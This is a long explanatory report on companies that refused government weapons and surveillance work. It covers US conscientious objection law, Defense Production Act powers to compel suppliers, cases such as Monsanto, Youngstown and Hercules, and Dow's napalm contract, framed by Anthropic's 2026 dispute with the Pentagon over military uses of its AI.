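# Corporate refusal of weapons and surveillance work before AI, and what it implies for AI developers

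## What counts as a company refusing on grounds of conscience?

Governments rely on private companies for most of their weapons and much of their surveillance. Since the Second World War, some of these companies have refused particular work, such as supplying ingredients for nerve gas or parts for landmines, wiretapping without a warrant, and weakening encryption. Others complied with similar requests. A corporate refusal is a company's decision, whatever its motive, not to bid for, sell, build or hand over something a government wants, or not to renew a contract for it.

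In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, rejected a Pentagon demand to drop its limits on two military uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal targeting. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not "in good conscience" comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Pentagon standoff signals a broader corporate pushback* (2026). People disagree about whether a company can have a conscience, but the law on individual objectors is a useful place to start because legislators and judges have had to decide what a claim of conscience must contain and how to check it.

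### What the law asks of an individual

Broadly, conscientious objection means refusing to take part in something the law permits or requires because one judges it morally wrong. US military law uses a narrower definition. *Conscientious Objectors* (2017), the Department of Defense's instruction on claims by serving members, requires opposition to "any form of war or the bearing of arms" that comes from sincere moral, ethical or religious belief. A belief that rests solely on policy, pragmatism, expediency or political views does not count. Applicants must show by clear and convincing evidence that their belief is "firm, fixed, sincere, and deeply held". Class 1-O objectors oppose all military service and are discharged, while Class 1-A-O objectors oppose only combat and can keep serving in unarmed duties. Those duties can include a post aboard a warship, so long as the objector has no direct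 part in operating its weapons.

Men facing the draft had to meet three similar tests to qualify as conscientious objectors. They had to oppose war in any form, base that opposition on religious training and belief, and be sincere. The U.S. Supreme Court listed these tests in *Clay, aka Ali v. United States*, the boxer Muhammad Ali's 1971 case. Earlier that year, it had decided *Gillette v. United States* on the words "war in any form."

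In *Gillette* the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the cases of two men who thought the Vietnam War unjust. Gillette had failed to report for induction, though he would have fought in a war of national defence or a United Nations peacekeeping operation. Louis Negre, a devout Catholic already in the Army, came to his view of the war after his infantry training and asked for a discharge. Eight of the nine justices ruled against both men, but not because they doubted either man's sincerity.

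Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion first interpreted the statute's phrase "war in any form" as covering only people who object to every war. The constitutional question was harder because some faiths teach believers to fight in just wars and stay out of unjust ones, so exempting only pacifists seemed to favour some religions over others. Marshall answered that Congress had neutral reasons for its line, chiefly fairness in deciding "who serves when not all serve". Objections to a particular war vary almost without limit and change with events. They can concern the war's purpose, its legality or the character of the enemy. A footnote that bears directly on companies adds "whether certain weapons should be used at all". Because these objections often draw on the same facts as ordinary political disagreement, officials would struggle to separate the two. A man who was more articulate or better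 advised might win the exemption over another with the same complaint.

In the ruling, Marshall wrote that Congress could reasonably have exempted selective objectors, and he declined to adopt the government's broad argument that such exemptions inherently threaten democratic decisions. William O. Douglas, the lone dissenter, would have protected individual conscience whether or not its source was religious.

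Hardly any company would pass the test that Gillette failed, because companies almost always object selectively, to a particular war, weapon or use and not to all military work. They sell to the military and decline one product or one use. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon when it refused to allow two uses. In 2018, Google's employees forced the company to give up its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse aerial surveillance imagery with AI. Yet in December 2025 the Pentagon announced that it would deploy Google's Gemini models, as Fortune's *In its fight with the Pentagon Anthropic confronts one of the biggest* (2026) reported. The closest match in military law is the soldier in Class 1-A-O, who serves but will not fight, though that soldier objects to fighting in any war.

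Marshall's argument about fairness applies only partly to companies, because the government does not conscript another company when one declines to bid. The argument is somewhat stronger where the law can compel a supplier, as under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put defence orders first. His point about evidence applies fully to companies. An objection to one weapon or one use is hard to distinguish from a political opinion or a business calculation, and a company has more reasons than a draftee to mix these motives.

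### Five forms of refusal

A company that does not want a government's business can choose not to bid. It breaks no duty, does not have to give a reason, and usually leaves no record of its decision.

Refusing a sale goes a step further, because a buyer has already asked. *War and the Business Corporation* (Orts, 2002) adapts an example from the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars that publishes influential summaries of US law. A computer maker is about to sell three powerful machines to a North African country when the State Department announces that an export ban will take effect within days. Contracts signed before then will stay legal, but the department urges companies to comply early. The computer maker does not sign, giving up about $6 million in earnings. Orts considers the refusal ethically required, and the Institute's principles allow it because they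 let managers weigh ethics as well as profit. This case is easier than most real ones because the company's own government wanted it to refuse.

A company can also complete its contract and then decline to renew it. Google did this with Maven, announcing in June 2018 that it would let the contract expire in 2019, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). This way, the company honors its contract and the government has time to find a replacement.

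Selling with use restrictions is a partial refusal. A use restriction is a supplier's condition on what a buyer may do with a product or service, and Anthropic's two limits are examples. Because the buyer still gets the product, disputes tend to come later, when the buyer wants to use it in a way the condition forbids. A contract can also restrict the supplier. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* notes that Project Nimbus, the cloud-computing contract that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021, contains terms that bar the companies from denying service to particular government bodies or halting it under boycott pressure. A supplier that accepts such terms gives up most of its later chances to refuse.

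Defying an order is different in kind because the company breaks the law. The American Law Institute's principles require a corporation to obey the law "to the same extent as a natural person", and they do not let managers treat the penalty as just another cost. Orts accepts the rule but thinks serious moral considerations can override it, and cites companies in Nazi Germany, which could not justify war profits by saying they had obeyed the law. A company that contests an order in court and obeys if it loses is not defying it in this strict sense, because it is using the law, much as Negre did when he asked a court for his discharge.

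### Motives, and how to test them

The form of a refusal reveals little about the company's motive, which may be moral, legal, commercial or reputational. A company with a moral motive judges the work to be wrong. One with a legal motive fears that the work would break the law or expose it to lawsuits. For example, Orts describes how a federal court in 2002 allowed claims against Royal Dutch/Shell to proceed over its alleged complicity in killings and torture by Nigerian forces. A company with a commercial motive judges that the work would be unprofitable, and one with a reputational motive is concerned about what customers, investors, recruits or the public will think.

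Commercial concerns seem to deter commercial AI firms from Pentagon work more than worries about reputation do. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed about 111 such firms. About 71 percent disagreed that the Pentagon uses easily understood terms and conditions. Only 3.6 percent agreed or strongly agreed that a Pentagon contract would hurt their image, and 6.3 percent that it might hurt their business. In follow-up interviews, some executives said that a Pentagon contract raised their standing with commercial customers, who saw it as a sign that the product was secure. The survey probably understates objections to military work, because Bowne was serving in the US military and firms with strong objections may have been less willing to answer. Even so, it shows that a firm's absence from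 the defence market is weak evidence of a conscientious objection.

Company statements do not settle whether a refusal was made on grounds of conscience either. Many people share in a company's decision, and the statement explaining it has to satisfy staff, shareholders, customers and sometimes a court. A manager who acts on principle may describe the choice as good business to reassure investors, and one who is avoiding a bad contract may cite principle. In 2026, Amodei cited conscience but also argued that current AI is too unreliable to power autonomous weapons without risking American lives. That second reason could lapse as the technology improves, though it is also partly moral, because an unreliable weapon might kill the wrong people. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary, instead accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control" the US military, in posts quoted in Fortune's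 *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Both men were parties to the dispute, so neither account can settle what Amodei's motives were.

Military law deals with the same difficulty by looking at conduct. The Department of Defense tells its reviewers to give substantial weight to an applicant's past conduct and to ask whether it rules out expediency as the basis of the claim. A historian can similarly ask whether a company had a written policy before the dispute began, whether it gave up money, and whether it treated other customers the same way.

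Google's exit from Maven does poorly on two of these. The company published its AI Principles, which ruled out designing AI for weapons, only after announcing that it would not renew the contract. Senior defence officials also criticised it for withdrawing from Maven while continuing to work in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. The employees who protested feared that their work could help to kill people, and there is little reason to doubt them. It is less clear whether the executives shared that objection or wanted to end a revolt.

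Anthropic's refusal put a $200 million contract at risk, along with any business it would lose if the Pentagon carried out its threat to label the company a "supply chain risk". The press coverage is less clear about how old the policy is. Fortune described the two limits as contract terms that the Pentagon wanted removed, which would make them older than the dispute, while Axios called them restrictions that Anthropic had proposed. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) criticizes the company's consistency, objecting that its published "constitution", which sets out the values it trains into Claude, does not govern the version of Claude deployed to the military. This is a strong objection to any claim that Claude follows one code everywhere, but a weaker one to the refusal itself, since Anthropic was defending the two limits against that same military customer.

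None of the tests is conclusive. A company can write a policy for show, or give up one contract in the hope of winning better ones. It may treat two governments differently because their laws differ. A late policy does not prove bad faith. The military recognises beliefs that formed only after a draft notice arrived, provided the applicant can explain how they developed. Mixed motives do not rule out conscience either. The instruction excludes beliefs that rest "solely" on expediency or politics, and the same allowance seems right for companies.

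### Where in the supply chain a refusal falls

The word "supplier" covers companies at very different distances from a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) quotes the legal definition of a defence contractor, which is a person or firm that "enters into a contract directly with the DOD". Such companies are prime contractors, and the largest, Lockheed Martin, received $61.4 billion in defence contracts in fiscal year 2023 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2025). A prime contractor buys major parts from subcontractors, which buy components and materials from companies further down the supply chain. A firm at the bottom may sell another manufacturer a general-purpose chemical or switch and never deal with the military.

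A small company low in this chain can have more power to obstruct than a large one at the top. Solid rocket motors need ammonium perchlorate, and in 2020 only one US source was certified to supply it to motor makers, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Until a second was certified in 2021, the first was close to a sole supplier, meaning the only practical source of something the government needs, and its refusal would have affected every American maker of those motors. Where other sources exist, a refusal usually leads to substitution, in which the government gets the same thing from someone else.

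Refusals at this level are also hard to detect, because an ingredient maker that declines an order is turning down another company, and the government may never hear of it. The Pentagon has more than 200,000 suppliers and cannot identify many of those in the lower tiers, according to *GAO Finds DoD Has Not Identified Lower-Tier Suppliers*, Defense Daily's report on findings by Congress's audit office.

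### The end of the period, and the refusals nobody recorded

The history of refusals before AI ends around 2018 with Maven, where the disputed product was AI itself. Earlier disputes concerned chemicals, weapon parts, telephone networks and encryption. Bloomberg Government reports that the Maven dispute set back the Pentagon's work on military AI and drew attention to its reliance on technology workers. Because Maven shaped the later disputes between AI developers and the military, those disputes can be used to test the older precedents but not as independent evidence for them.

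The older cases are also an incomplete sample, because only some of them were recorded. *The “Shrinking” Defense Industrial Base* (Hyatt and Everhart, 2024) gives an idea of how many departures from defence work go unexplained. The study used contract records to identify 83,175 prime contractors that had apparently stopped working for the Pentagon by fiscal year 2022. Hyatt and Everhart sent a survey to about 45,000 of them, and 679 confirmed that they had left and said why. Roughly a third of those blamed some unfavourable feature of working with the Pentagon. Even allowing for the study's finding that existing estimates of exits are probably inflated by about half, the survey captured a reason for only a tiny share of departures. It also left out every company that had never held a prime contract, including firms that had always declined to bid and ingredient makers that had sold only to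 other manufacturers.

The known refusals became public because employees protested, a case reached court, officials complained or the company wanted credit, so the record favours well-known firms and open conflict. It probably also makes punishment look more common than it is, because a government that quietly buys from another supplier attracts no press coverage. Secrecy rules can forbid a company to reveal that it received a surveillance demand, let alone that it resisted. Quiet compliance leaves just as little evidence, so the famous cases cannot show how often companies refuse or how much refusing usually hurts them.

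## How can a government force or punish a supplier that refuses?

In June 1940, US officials asked the Ford Motor Company to build 9,000 Rolls-Royce Merlin aircraft engines, 6,000 for Britain and 3,000 for the United States. Edsel Ford, the company's president, agreed. After Lord Beaverbrook, Britain's minister of aircraft production, announced the deal, Edsel's father, Henry, called it off. Henry opposed American involvement in the war and said he would build engines to defend the United States, but not for a foreign country at war.

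The government did not try to compel him. It went to Packard, a Detroit maker of luxury cars, which signed a contract in September to build the same 9,000 engines for about $130 million. Packard ran its first Merlin in August 1941 and had built about 55,500 by the end of the war, roughly a third of all Merlins made. Henry Ford's refusal therefore delayed American production of the Merlin by a few months at most. His company lost little business, because it was soon building other aircraft engines and B-24 bombers for the American forces. His objection also did not extend to Ford's British subsidiary, which built some 30,000 Merlins at a factory near Manchester.

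### Compulsory orders in 1940

On September 16, 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Selective Training and Service Act, which began the first peacetime draft in US history. Section 9 also let the president, through the War or Navy Department, order goods from any firm that usually made them or could make them. The firm had to accept the order, put it ahead of all its other work, and fill it at a price the department considered reasonable. If it refused, the president could take over the plant, and the people responsible faced up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine.

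Congress had passed almost the same power as section 9 in 1916, for use in war or when war was imminent. The 1940 law extended it to peacetime, and supporters in the Senate argued that a government drafting men should be able to draft factories too. Despite the timing, section 9 was probably not a response to Ford. It would have fitted Ford's case badly, since two-thirds of the Merlins were for Britain and not for an American department. A version of the power survives in the Selective Service Act of 1948.

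### What Title I of the Defense Production Act requires

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950, during the first months of the Korean War. Title I contains its powers to compel suppliers, which do not cover every demand a government makes of a company. Surveillance cases, for example, have depended on other laws, such as the All Writs Act of 1789.

The power that officials use most lets the president require companies to perform contracts he considers necessary for national defence before any other work. It comes from the statute, printed in the United States Code's *Defense Production* (2015). A purchase order with this priority is called a rated order. *Subpart 11.6* of the government's purchasing rules labels the two grades of rated order DO and DX. A DO order goes ahead of unrated work, and a DX order goes ahead of both DO orders and unrated work.

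Ratings also pass down the supply chain. A missile maker with a rated contract puts a rating on its own orders for switches and chemicals, so a company that has never dealt with the Pentagon can receive a rated order from another manufacturer. The order must include a statement that it is certified for national defence use, so the company will know the order is rated.

The statute also lets the president require "acceptance and performance" from anyone he finds capable of the work, because priority alone would not affect a company that turned the order down. The Commerce Department's rule, *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) in the Code of Federal Regulations, implements this power by requiring suppliers to accept every rated order unless an exception applies. They cannot charge more or impose different terms than they would for a comparable unrated order.

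Title I also contains a broader power called allocation, which lets the president decide who gets scarce goods, services or factory capacity, and attach whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. During the Korean War the government used it to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. As with rated orders, companies must accept allocation orders and may not discriminate in prices or terms, under the eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting defence needs any other way would cause appreciable hardship. An ordinary rated order needs no such finding. The outer limits of allocation are mostly guesswork because governments have barely used it since the Korean War. *What the Defense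 Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) credits this finding about its use to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court.

A supplier does have some grounds for turning a rated order down. It must reject an order that it cannot fill by the requested date, but it has to offer the earliest date it can manage, and it cannot use unrated orders as an excuse. It may also reject an order in five situations:

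- The buyer will not or cannot meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale or payment.
- The supplier does not sell the item or perform the service.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has sold none for two years.
- The buyer makes the item itself, unless the buyer is the US government.
- Filling the order would break another Commerce Department rule or order issued under the same laws.

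Conscience is not one of the permitted grounds for rejecting an order. The supplier may not use the permitted grounds to discriminate among customers, and the Commerce Department can override all of them. A supplier normally has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, but in some emergencies it may have only six hours. If it rejects the order, it must give its reasons in writing.

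Wilful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison, according to SkyWater Technology's *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), a chipmaker's guide for its suppliers. The fine is small for a large company. An injunction would be more serious, because a court could make the supplier stop all other work until it had finished the rated orders. Executives who defied the court could be held in contempt.

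Section 707 of the Act shields companies from damages for anything they do or fail to do as a result of complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Eastern Air Lines sued the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas for delivering about 90 jets late during the Vietnam War. Military work had delayed the airliners, often because officials had made informal requests rather than issued formal orders. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million, but in 1976 a federal appeals court threw out the verdict and held that the Act also protected companies that complied with informal requests. The ruling makes it safer for suppliers to cooperate informally, so officials can more easily get what they want without a formal order that someone could challenge.

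### Whether Congress renewed the Act

Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it. A defence law passed in December 2025 extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Congress then extended it to December 11, 2026, in a stopgap spending law that the president signed in early September, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) changes nothing in the Act except its expiry date, so suppliers' duties stayed the same in the autumn of 2026.

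The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a larger revision, which was still a bill in August 2026. The bill would extend the Act to September 2031 and limit Title I's priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee had approved it 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill. The new limit might restrain a president less than it seems, because presidents keep dozens of declared national emergencies in force at once.

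Even a lapse would not free suppliers completely. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years. The longer one lasted from October 1990 to August 1991, spanning the Gulf War. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush used the Selective Service Act and other statutes so that military orders would still be filled. The Selective Service Act covers articles and materials for the armed forces, so it is a weaker basis for demanding a service.

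### A solvent maker with a policy

To see how these rules would apply to a company with a moral objection, suppose a small firm makes a very pure solvent and sells most of it to drug companies. Years ago, it adopted a written policy against selling to weapons manufacturers. Now a missile maker sends it a DO-rated order for 40 drums, for delivery by May 1.

The firm clearly cannot refuse the missile maker's order on the ground that it has promised its April output to a drug company, because the drug company's order is unrated. It also cannot quote a higher price to deter the missile maker. If it cannot deliver until June, it has to offer to deliver then. If the drug company sues because its order arrives late, section 707 should give the firm a defence.

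The firm's most promising argument is that its policy is one of its regularly established terms of sale. For example, it might require every customer to sign a promise not to use the solvent in weapons, which the missile maker refuses to do. Government lawyers would probably answer that "terms of sale or payment" means matters such as credit and minimum quantities. They could add that a term only weapons makers are likely to reject is just a way of discriminating against rated orders. Both readings are plausible, and no court seems to have ruled on which is correct.

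The firm could instead argue that it does not supply this item, since it has never sold solvent for weapons. That argument looks weak, because the missile maker would get the same liquid as the drug company. Rozenshtein, writing about the Pentagon's 2026 threat to use the Act against Anthropic, thinks the argument is more plausible for a service sold with use restrictions, because the supplier can say the restrictions are part of the product.

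The argument would be much stronger if the missile maker wanted a purer grade that the firm had never produced, but even then the law is not settled. Rozenshtein reports that agencies including the Federal Emergency Management Agency believe they can make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. Baker replies that if Congress meant that, it should have said so clearly. The 1940 law supports Baker's case, because Congress explicitly covered goods that a firm was merely capable of producing. But the DPA has similar wording, since it applies to anyone "capable" of performing the contract.

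If the Commerce Department directed the firm to accept, both arguments would be much weaker. The firm would have to show that the statute itself did not allow the order. Rozenshtein expects that a company would comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which courts sometimes grant within days. The firm could then challenge the order without risking prosecution, although the first drums might leave before the court acted.

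The missile maker would probably buy from someone else if it could, and no court would decide who was right. This is one reason there is so little case law on the Act. Another, Baker points out, is that officials can often get their way just by having the power. The 1990 dispute over nerve gas ingredients also ended without a court ruling on whether a supplier could refuse.

### Monsanto's letter of November 17, 1972

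Monsanto was in a similar position to the solvent maker in 1972. It made polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), toxic and long-lasting chemicals used mainly in electrical equipment. As environmental concern grew, it stopped selling one of them, Aroclor 1242, for certain uses. On November 14, 1972, the U.S. Department of Commerce (1972) directed Monsanto to accept a rated order for 3,000 pounds of Aroclor 1242 from Emerson and Cuming, a Massachusetts manufacturer, and to ship the first 600 pounds within a week. The directive cited section 101 of the DPA, which contains the main Title I powers.

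Monsanto wrote back three days later. W. B. Papageorge, its manager of environmental protection, said the company no longer sold Aroclor 1242 for the use that Emerson and Cuming apparently had in mind. He pointed out that the Commerce Department had approved this policy and that acceptable alternatives existed, and he respectfully questioned "the wisdom of your directing us to sell this material". The letter ended with procedures for Emerson and Cuming to follow, which Monsanto believed the Act required. It reads more like a conditional offer to sell than a flat refusal.

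Less than two years later the department directed Monsanto to ship three drums of the same chemical to the missile division of Raytheon, a defence contractor. In August 1974 Monsanto agreed, provided that Raytheon bought on its standard terms and signed a special undertaking in which PCB customers agreed to protect Monsanto against legal claims arising from the chemical. Monsanto relied on its ordinary terms of sale, as the solvent maker might, but it did so to limit its liability, not to keep its product out of missiles.

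In the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), Joel Dodge, an attorney at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, said the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something "deemed unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service." Dodge may be strictly right, since Monsanto was still making Aroclor 1242 for other customers. But the department ordered Monsanto to sell it for a use that the company had ruled out on environmental grounds. The 1972 directive is therefore a small precedent for overriding a use restriction. It shows what officials were willing to order, but no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

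### Seizing the factory

Governments have also taken over companies' property, although usually because of labour disputes. In April 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his Chicago office after he defied a wartime labour board. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized steel mills, but the Supreme Court ruled against him.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike over pay. President Truman ordered his secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and that June the Supreme Court ruled for them, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had neither. Two statutes, the DPA and the Selective Service Act, did allow seizures under certain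 conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. Its lawyers said the DPA's procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis.

Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in Youngstown has influenced later courts more than the majority opinion. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised an action and weakest when Congress had opposed it. He put the seizure in the weakest category because Congress had set out other ways to handle such disputes.

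The ruling helps a reluctant supplier less than its fame suggests. A president who issues a rated order is using a power that Congress granted, so the supplier has to argue about what the statute covers. *Youngstown* matters more if the president goes beyond the statute, for instance by seizing a refusing company's plant under the DPA. Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let the DPA's power to requisition property expire in 1953. The Selective Service Act still allows the government to take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order placed under that law, but the president would have to follow its procedure.

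### The risk of obeying

Obeying an order can be expensive too. Between 1964 and 1968 the government used DPA contracts to buy Agent Orange, a herbicide it sprayed over Vietnam to destroy crops and forest cover. The military specified the formula and told the manufacturers to mark the drums with an orange band and not to identify the contents. Veterans later sued the manufacturers, blaming the herbicide for cancers and other illnesses. In 1984 the companies settled for $180 million. Hercules paid about $18.8 million, and the much smaller Wm. T. Thompson Company about $3.1 million.

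The two companies asked the government to reimburse them. They argued that by dictating the formula, it had implicitly guaranteed that the product was safe to make and sell, and had implicitly agreed to cover their losses. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court rejected both arguments six to two. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a buyer who supplies a specification promises only that the supplier can make a satisfactory product by following it, not that the buyer will pay if outsiders sue. He also thought it unlikely that officials had implicitly agreed to cover the losses, because they generally cannot commit the government to open-ended payments that Congress has not approved.

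The companies had also relied on section 707. Rehnquist answered that it could protect a company from liability but did not oblige the government to pay if the company became liable anyway. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, thought the companies should at least have had a chance to prove what both sides understood when they made the contracts.

The decision leaves a cooperative supplier with some protection, but less than it might expect. Veterans who stayed out of the settlement lost in court because judges accepted that the companies had made what the government ordered. Hercules might also have won if it had gone to trial, but that defence was uncertain at the time and a loss could have been ruinous. A supplier can also ask for a written promise of reimbursement, which a 1958 law allows for some unusually dangerous defence work. Monsanto sought similar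 protection from private customers when it insisted that those buying PCBs accept liability.

Hercules paid nearly 1,900 times the DPA's maximum fine of $10,000. This comparison understates the consequences of refusing, because it leaves out prison, injunctions and lost business. Still, an executive thinking only about money could not assume that obeying was the safe choice.

### Losing the government's business

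Most governments never need to compel a supplier, because they can stop buying from it. US agencies can usually end a contract at any time for their own convenience. They then pay for the work done so far, plus a reasonable profit on it, but not the profit the supplier expected to earn on the rest. If a supplier quits partway through, the agency can declare it in default and charge it the extra cost of getting the work done elsewhere. That gives a company with a moral objection a strong reason to raise it before signing, or to wait until the contract expires.

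Excluding a company from government work is harsher. An agency can debar it from new federal contracts, generally for up to three years, for causes such as fraud or a wilful failure to perform. The purchasing rules allow debarment to protect the government but not to punish the company, and declining to bid is not a cause. Other laws allow the government to exclude suppliers as security risks. Officials can also act less formally, by writing the next contract with terms the company cannot meet or by preferring a competitor. Exclusion would be a modest loss for a company with many civilian customers, like Packard's rivals in 1940, but a missile maker with only one lawful buyer might not survive it.

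### Protection for speech

The Constitution gives contractors some protection if the government punishes them for what they say. The leading cases involve rubbish collection and towing rather than weapons. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, and often criticised the county's board in the local press. The board ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that the First Amendment protects independent contractors from losing government work in retaliation for speech. The Court decided *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake* on the same day by the same margin. The owner of an Illinois towing company had refused to contribute to the mayor's re-election campaign and had supported an opponent. The city then removed the company from its list of towing firms, and the Court allowed the company to sue.

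The protection has limits that matter to a company refusing weapons work. Courts weigh the contractor's interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its services well. The contractor must show that its speech was a substantial reason for the decision to end the contract, and the government still wins if it proves that it would have ended the contract anyway. In *Umbehr* the Court also left open whether the rule protects companies bidding for new work, which make up a large share of those a hostile official could hurt.

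The company's hardest problem is that refusing to supply something is not obviously speech. A buyer that wants a product without restrictions can reject a supplier that insists on them, just as it could reject one that charged too much. The First Amendment argument becomes stronger if the government does more than switch suppliers, particularly if officials complain about the company's public statements. If the Army stops buying the solvent because it needs a supplier for missiles, the firm probably has no claim. The firm has a much better claim if the Army also cancels its contract to supply military hospitals a week after the owner criticised the missile programme on television.

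### Religious objection

A company whose owners object on religious grounds has another possible defence. Under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, the federal government cannot substantially burden a person's exercise of religion unless it has a compelling reason and uses the least restrictive means. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that this law protects closely held companies, which have few owners. The evangelical family that owned Hobby Lobby, a chain of more than 500 craft shops, objected to federal rules requiring their employees' health insurance to cover some contraceptives that they believed could cause abortions. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that protecting the company protected the people who owned it. The government lost because it already had a less restrictive arrangement for religious charities and could have extended it to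 these companies.

Conestoga Wood Specialties, the other main company in the case, made cabinet parts and belonged to a Mennonite family. Mennonites have a long tradition of refusing to fight. If the Army sent a Mennonite-owned factory a rated order for weapon parts, the owners' religious claim would be about as strong as any company could make.

Few defence suppliers are like that. The largest have thousands of shareholders with no common faith, and Alito thought such companies were unlikely to bring religious claims often. Technology companies usually object on grounds of safety, human rights or democracy. The Supreme Court accepted deeply held moral beliefs as religious in some Vietnam-era draft cases, but it was interpreting the draft law. A company would also have trouble showing that a policy approved by its board was such a belief.

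National defence is also about as compelling an interest as a government can have. Courts have been unsympathetic to religious pacifists who object to paying taxes that fund the military. In 1999, a federal appeals court rejected a Quaker's claim that the 1993 law excused her from paying them, reasoning that the tax system could not work if everyone could withhold money for programmes they opposed. That reasoning applies less clearly to a supplier, because the government can excuse one company without excusing every taxpayer.

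A religious supplier's chances would probably depend on whether the government could buy the same thing elsewhere. If it could, buying from another company would clearly be a less restrictive means of getting it. A sole supplier, whose refusal would keep the weapon from being made, would have the weakest claim.

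## What did chemical companies do when asked for napalm and nerve gas?

In the late 1960s Dow Chemical kept making napalm for the Vietnam War through more than two hundred campus protests. In 1990 two other chemical companies, Occidental and Mobay, refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for nerve gas before most of the public knew that the Army had asked. For a time Dow was the only company making napalm, so it could have obstructed the government by refusing, but it did not. The power to obstruct the government therefore cannot by itself explain which companies refuse.

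### Dow's napalm contract

Napalm is petrol thickened into a jelly that clings to whatever it burns. Chemists at Harvard developed it in 1942 for the American military, which dropped it on Japanese and German cities to burn them. In 1965 the Air Force adopted a new version containing polystyrene, a common plastic. It invited Dow, a leading polystyrene producer, to bid, and Dow won a contract.

The contract was tiny for Dow. The company's president, H. D. Doan, said in *Dow Will Direct Its Efforts Toward a Better Tomorrow* (1967) that napalm made up less than half of one percent of the previous year's sales, or about $5 million, and that he expected the share to halve in 1967. All of Dow's government business came to less than five percent of sales. Time's *Dow Drops Napalm* later put napalm at about half of one percent of $1.6 billion, which would be $8 million. Doan said napalm's share of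 profits was smaller still, but Contakes and Jashinsky (2016) note in *Ethical Responsibilities in Military-Related Work* that the published figures may understate it.

Only ten Dow employees worked on napalm. When the protests began, none of the three men who ran Dow knew that the company made it, according to Contakes and Jashinsky. Dow's original decision to bid was therefore hardly a moral choice by its leaders. They had to decide later, in public, whether to defend work the company was already doing.

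At first, United Aircraft Corporation and Witco Chemical supplied napalm alongside Dow, and protesters targeted them too. By late 1967 both had stopped, leaving Dow as the sole producer. Doan mentioned the earlier producers but didn't explain why they had stopped. They may have wanted to escape the protests or simply lost the work, so it would be a mistake to count them as conscientious refusers.

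### The protests and the board's answer

Opponents of napalm objected largely to what it did to civilians. In 1965 the war correspondent Bernard Fall described flying with an attack on a Vietnamese village that the military called a "communist rest center". One aircraft dropped napalm to drive people into the open, and a second was to follow with fragmentation bombs. Fall doubted that any communists were in the village. *Ramparts*, a left-wing magazine, published his account and, in January 1967, colour photographs of napalm victims.

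Students for a Democratic Society, a radical student group, held a rally at Dow's headquarters in August 1966, and the first campus demonstration followed at Berkeley that October. Protesters boycotted Saran Wrap, Dow's best-known household product, and picketed Dow's plants and sales offices. They mainly targeted the recruiters Dow sent to universities. At Harvard, where chemists had invented napalm, students shut a recruiter in an office for seven hours. At the University of Wisconsin in October 1967, police with clubs broke up a sit-in, and the fighting injured 75 protesters and 10 officers, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm*.

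Dow's first public defence was that the decision was the government's. Its chairman, Carl Gerstacker, called the company "a supplier of goods to the defense department and not a policy maker". He argued that good citizenship required Dow to supply whatever the military thought it needed, if Dow was able to and the government had chosen the company. Critics compared this with the defence German industrialists used when they were tried after the Second World War. One protest slogan put "Nazi Ovens in 44" beside "Napalm in 66".

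In 1967 Dow's board spent two days of a meeting on the moral questions and decided to keep making napalm. Doan still began his published explanation with duty, writing that Dow "should produce those items which our fighting men need in time of war". He argued that American soldiers were already in Vietnam and had to defend themselves, however people felt about the war. He quoted letters from several of them, including one from a Medal of Honor winner who was thankful for napalm.

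Doan then went further than Gerstacker, saying that Dow had "made a moral judgment on the long-range goals of our government" and supported them. He rejected the comparison with Nazi Germany because the American government still answered to its people, and he said Dow would stop supporting it if despots took over. When critics asked whether Dow would accept history's judgment if the company turned out to be wrong, he said yes.

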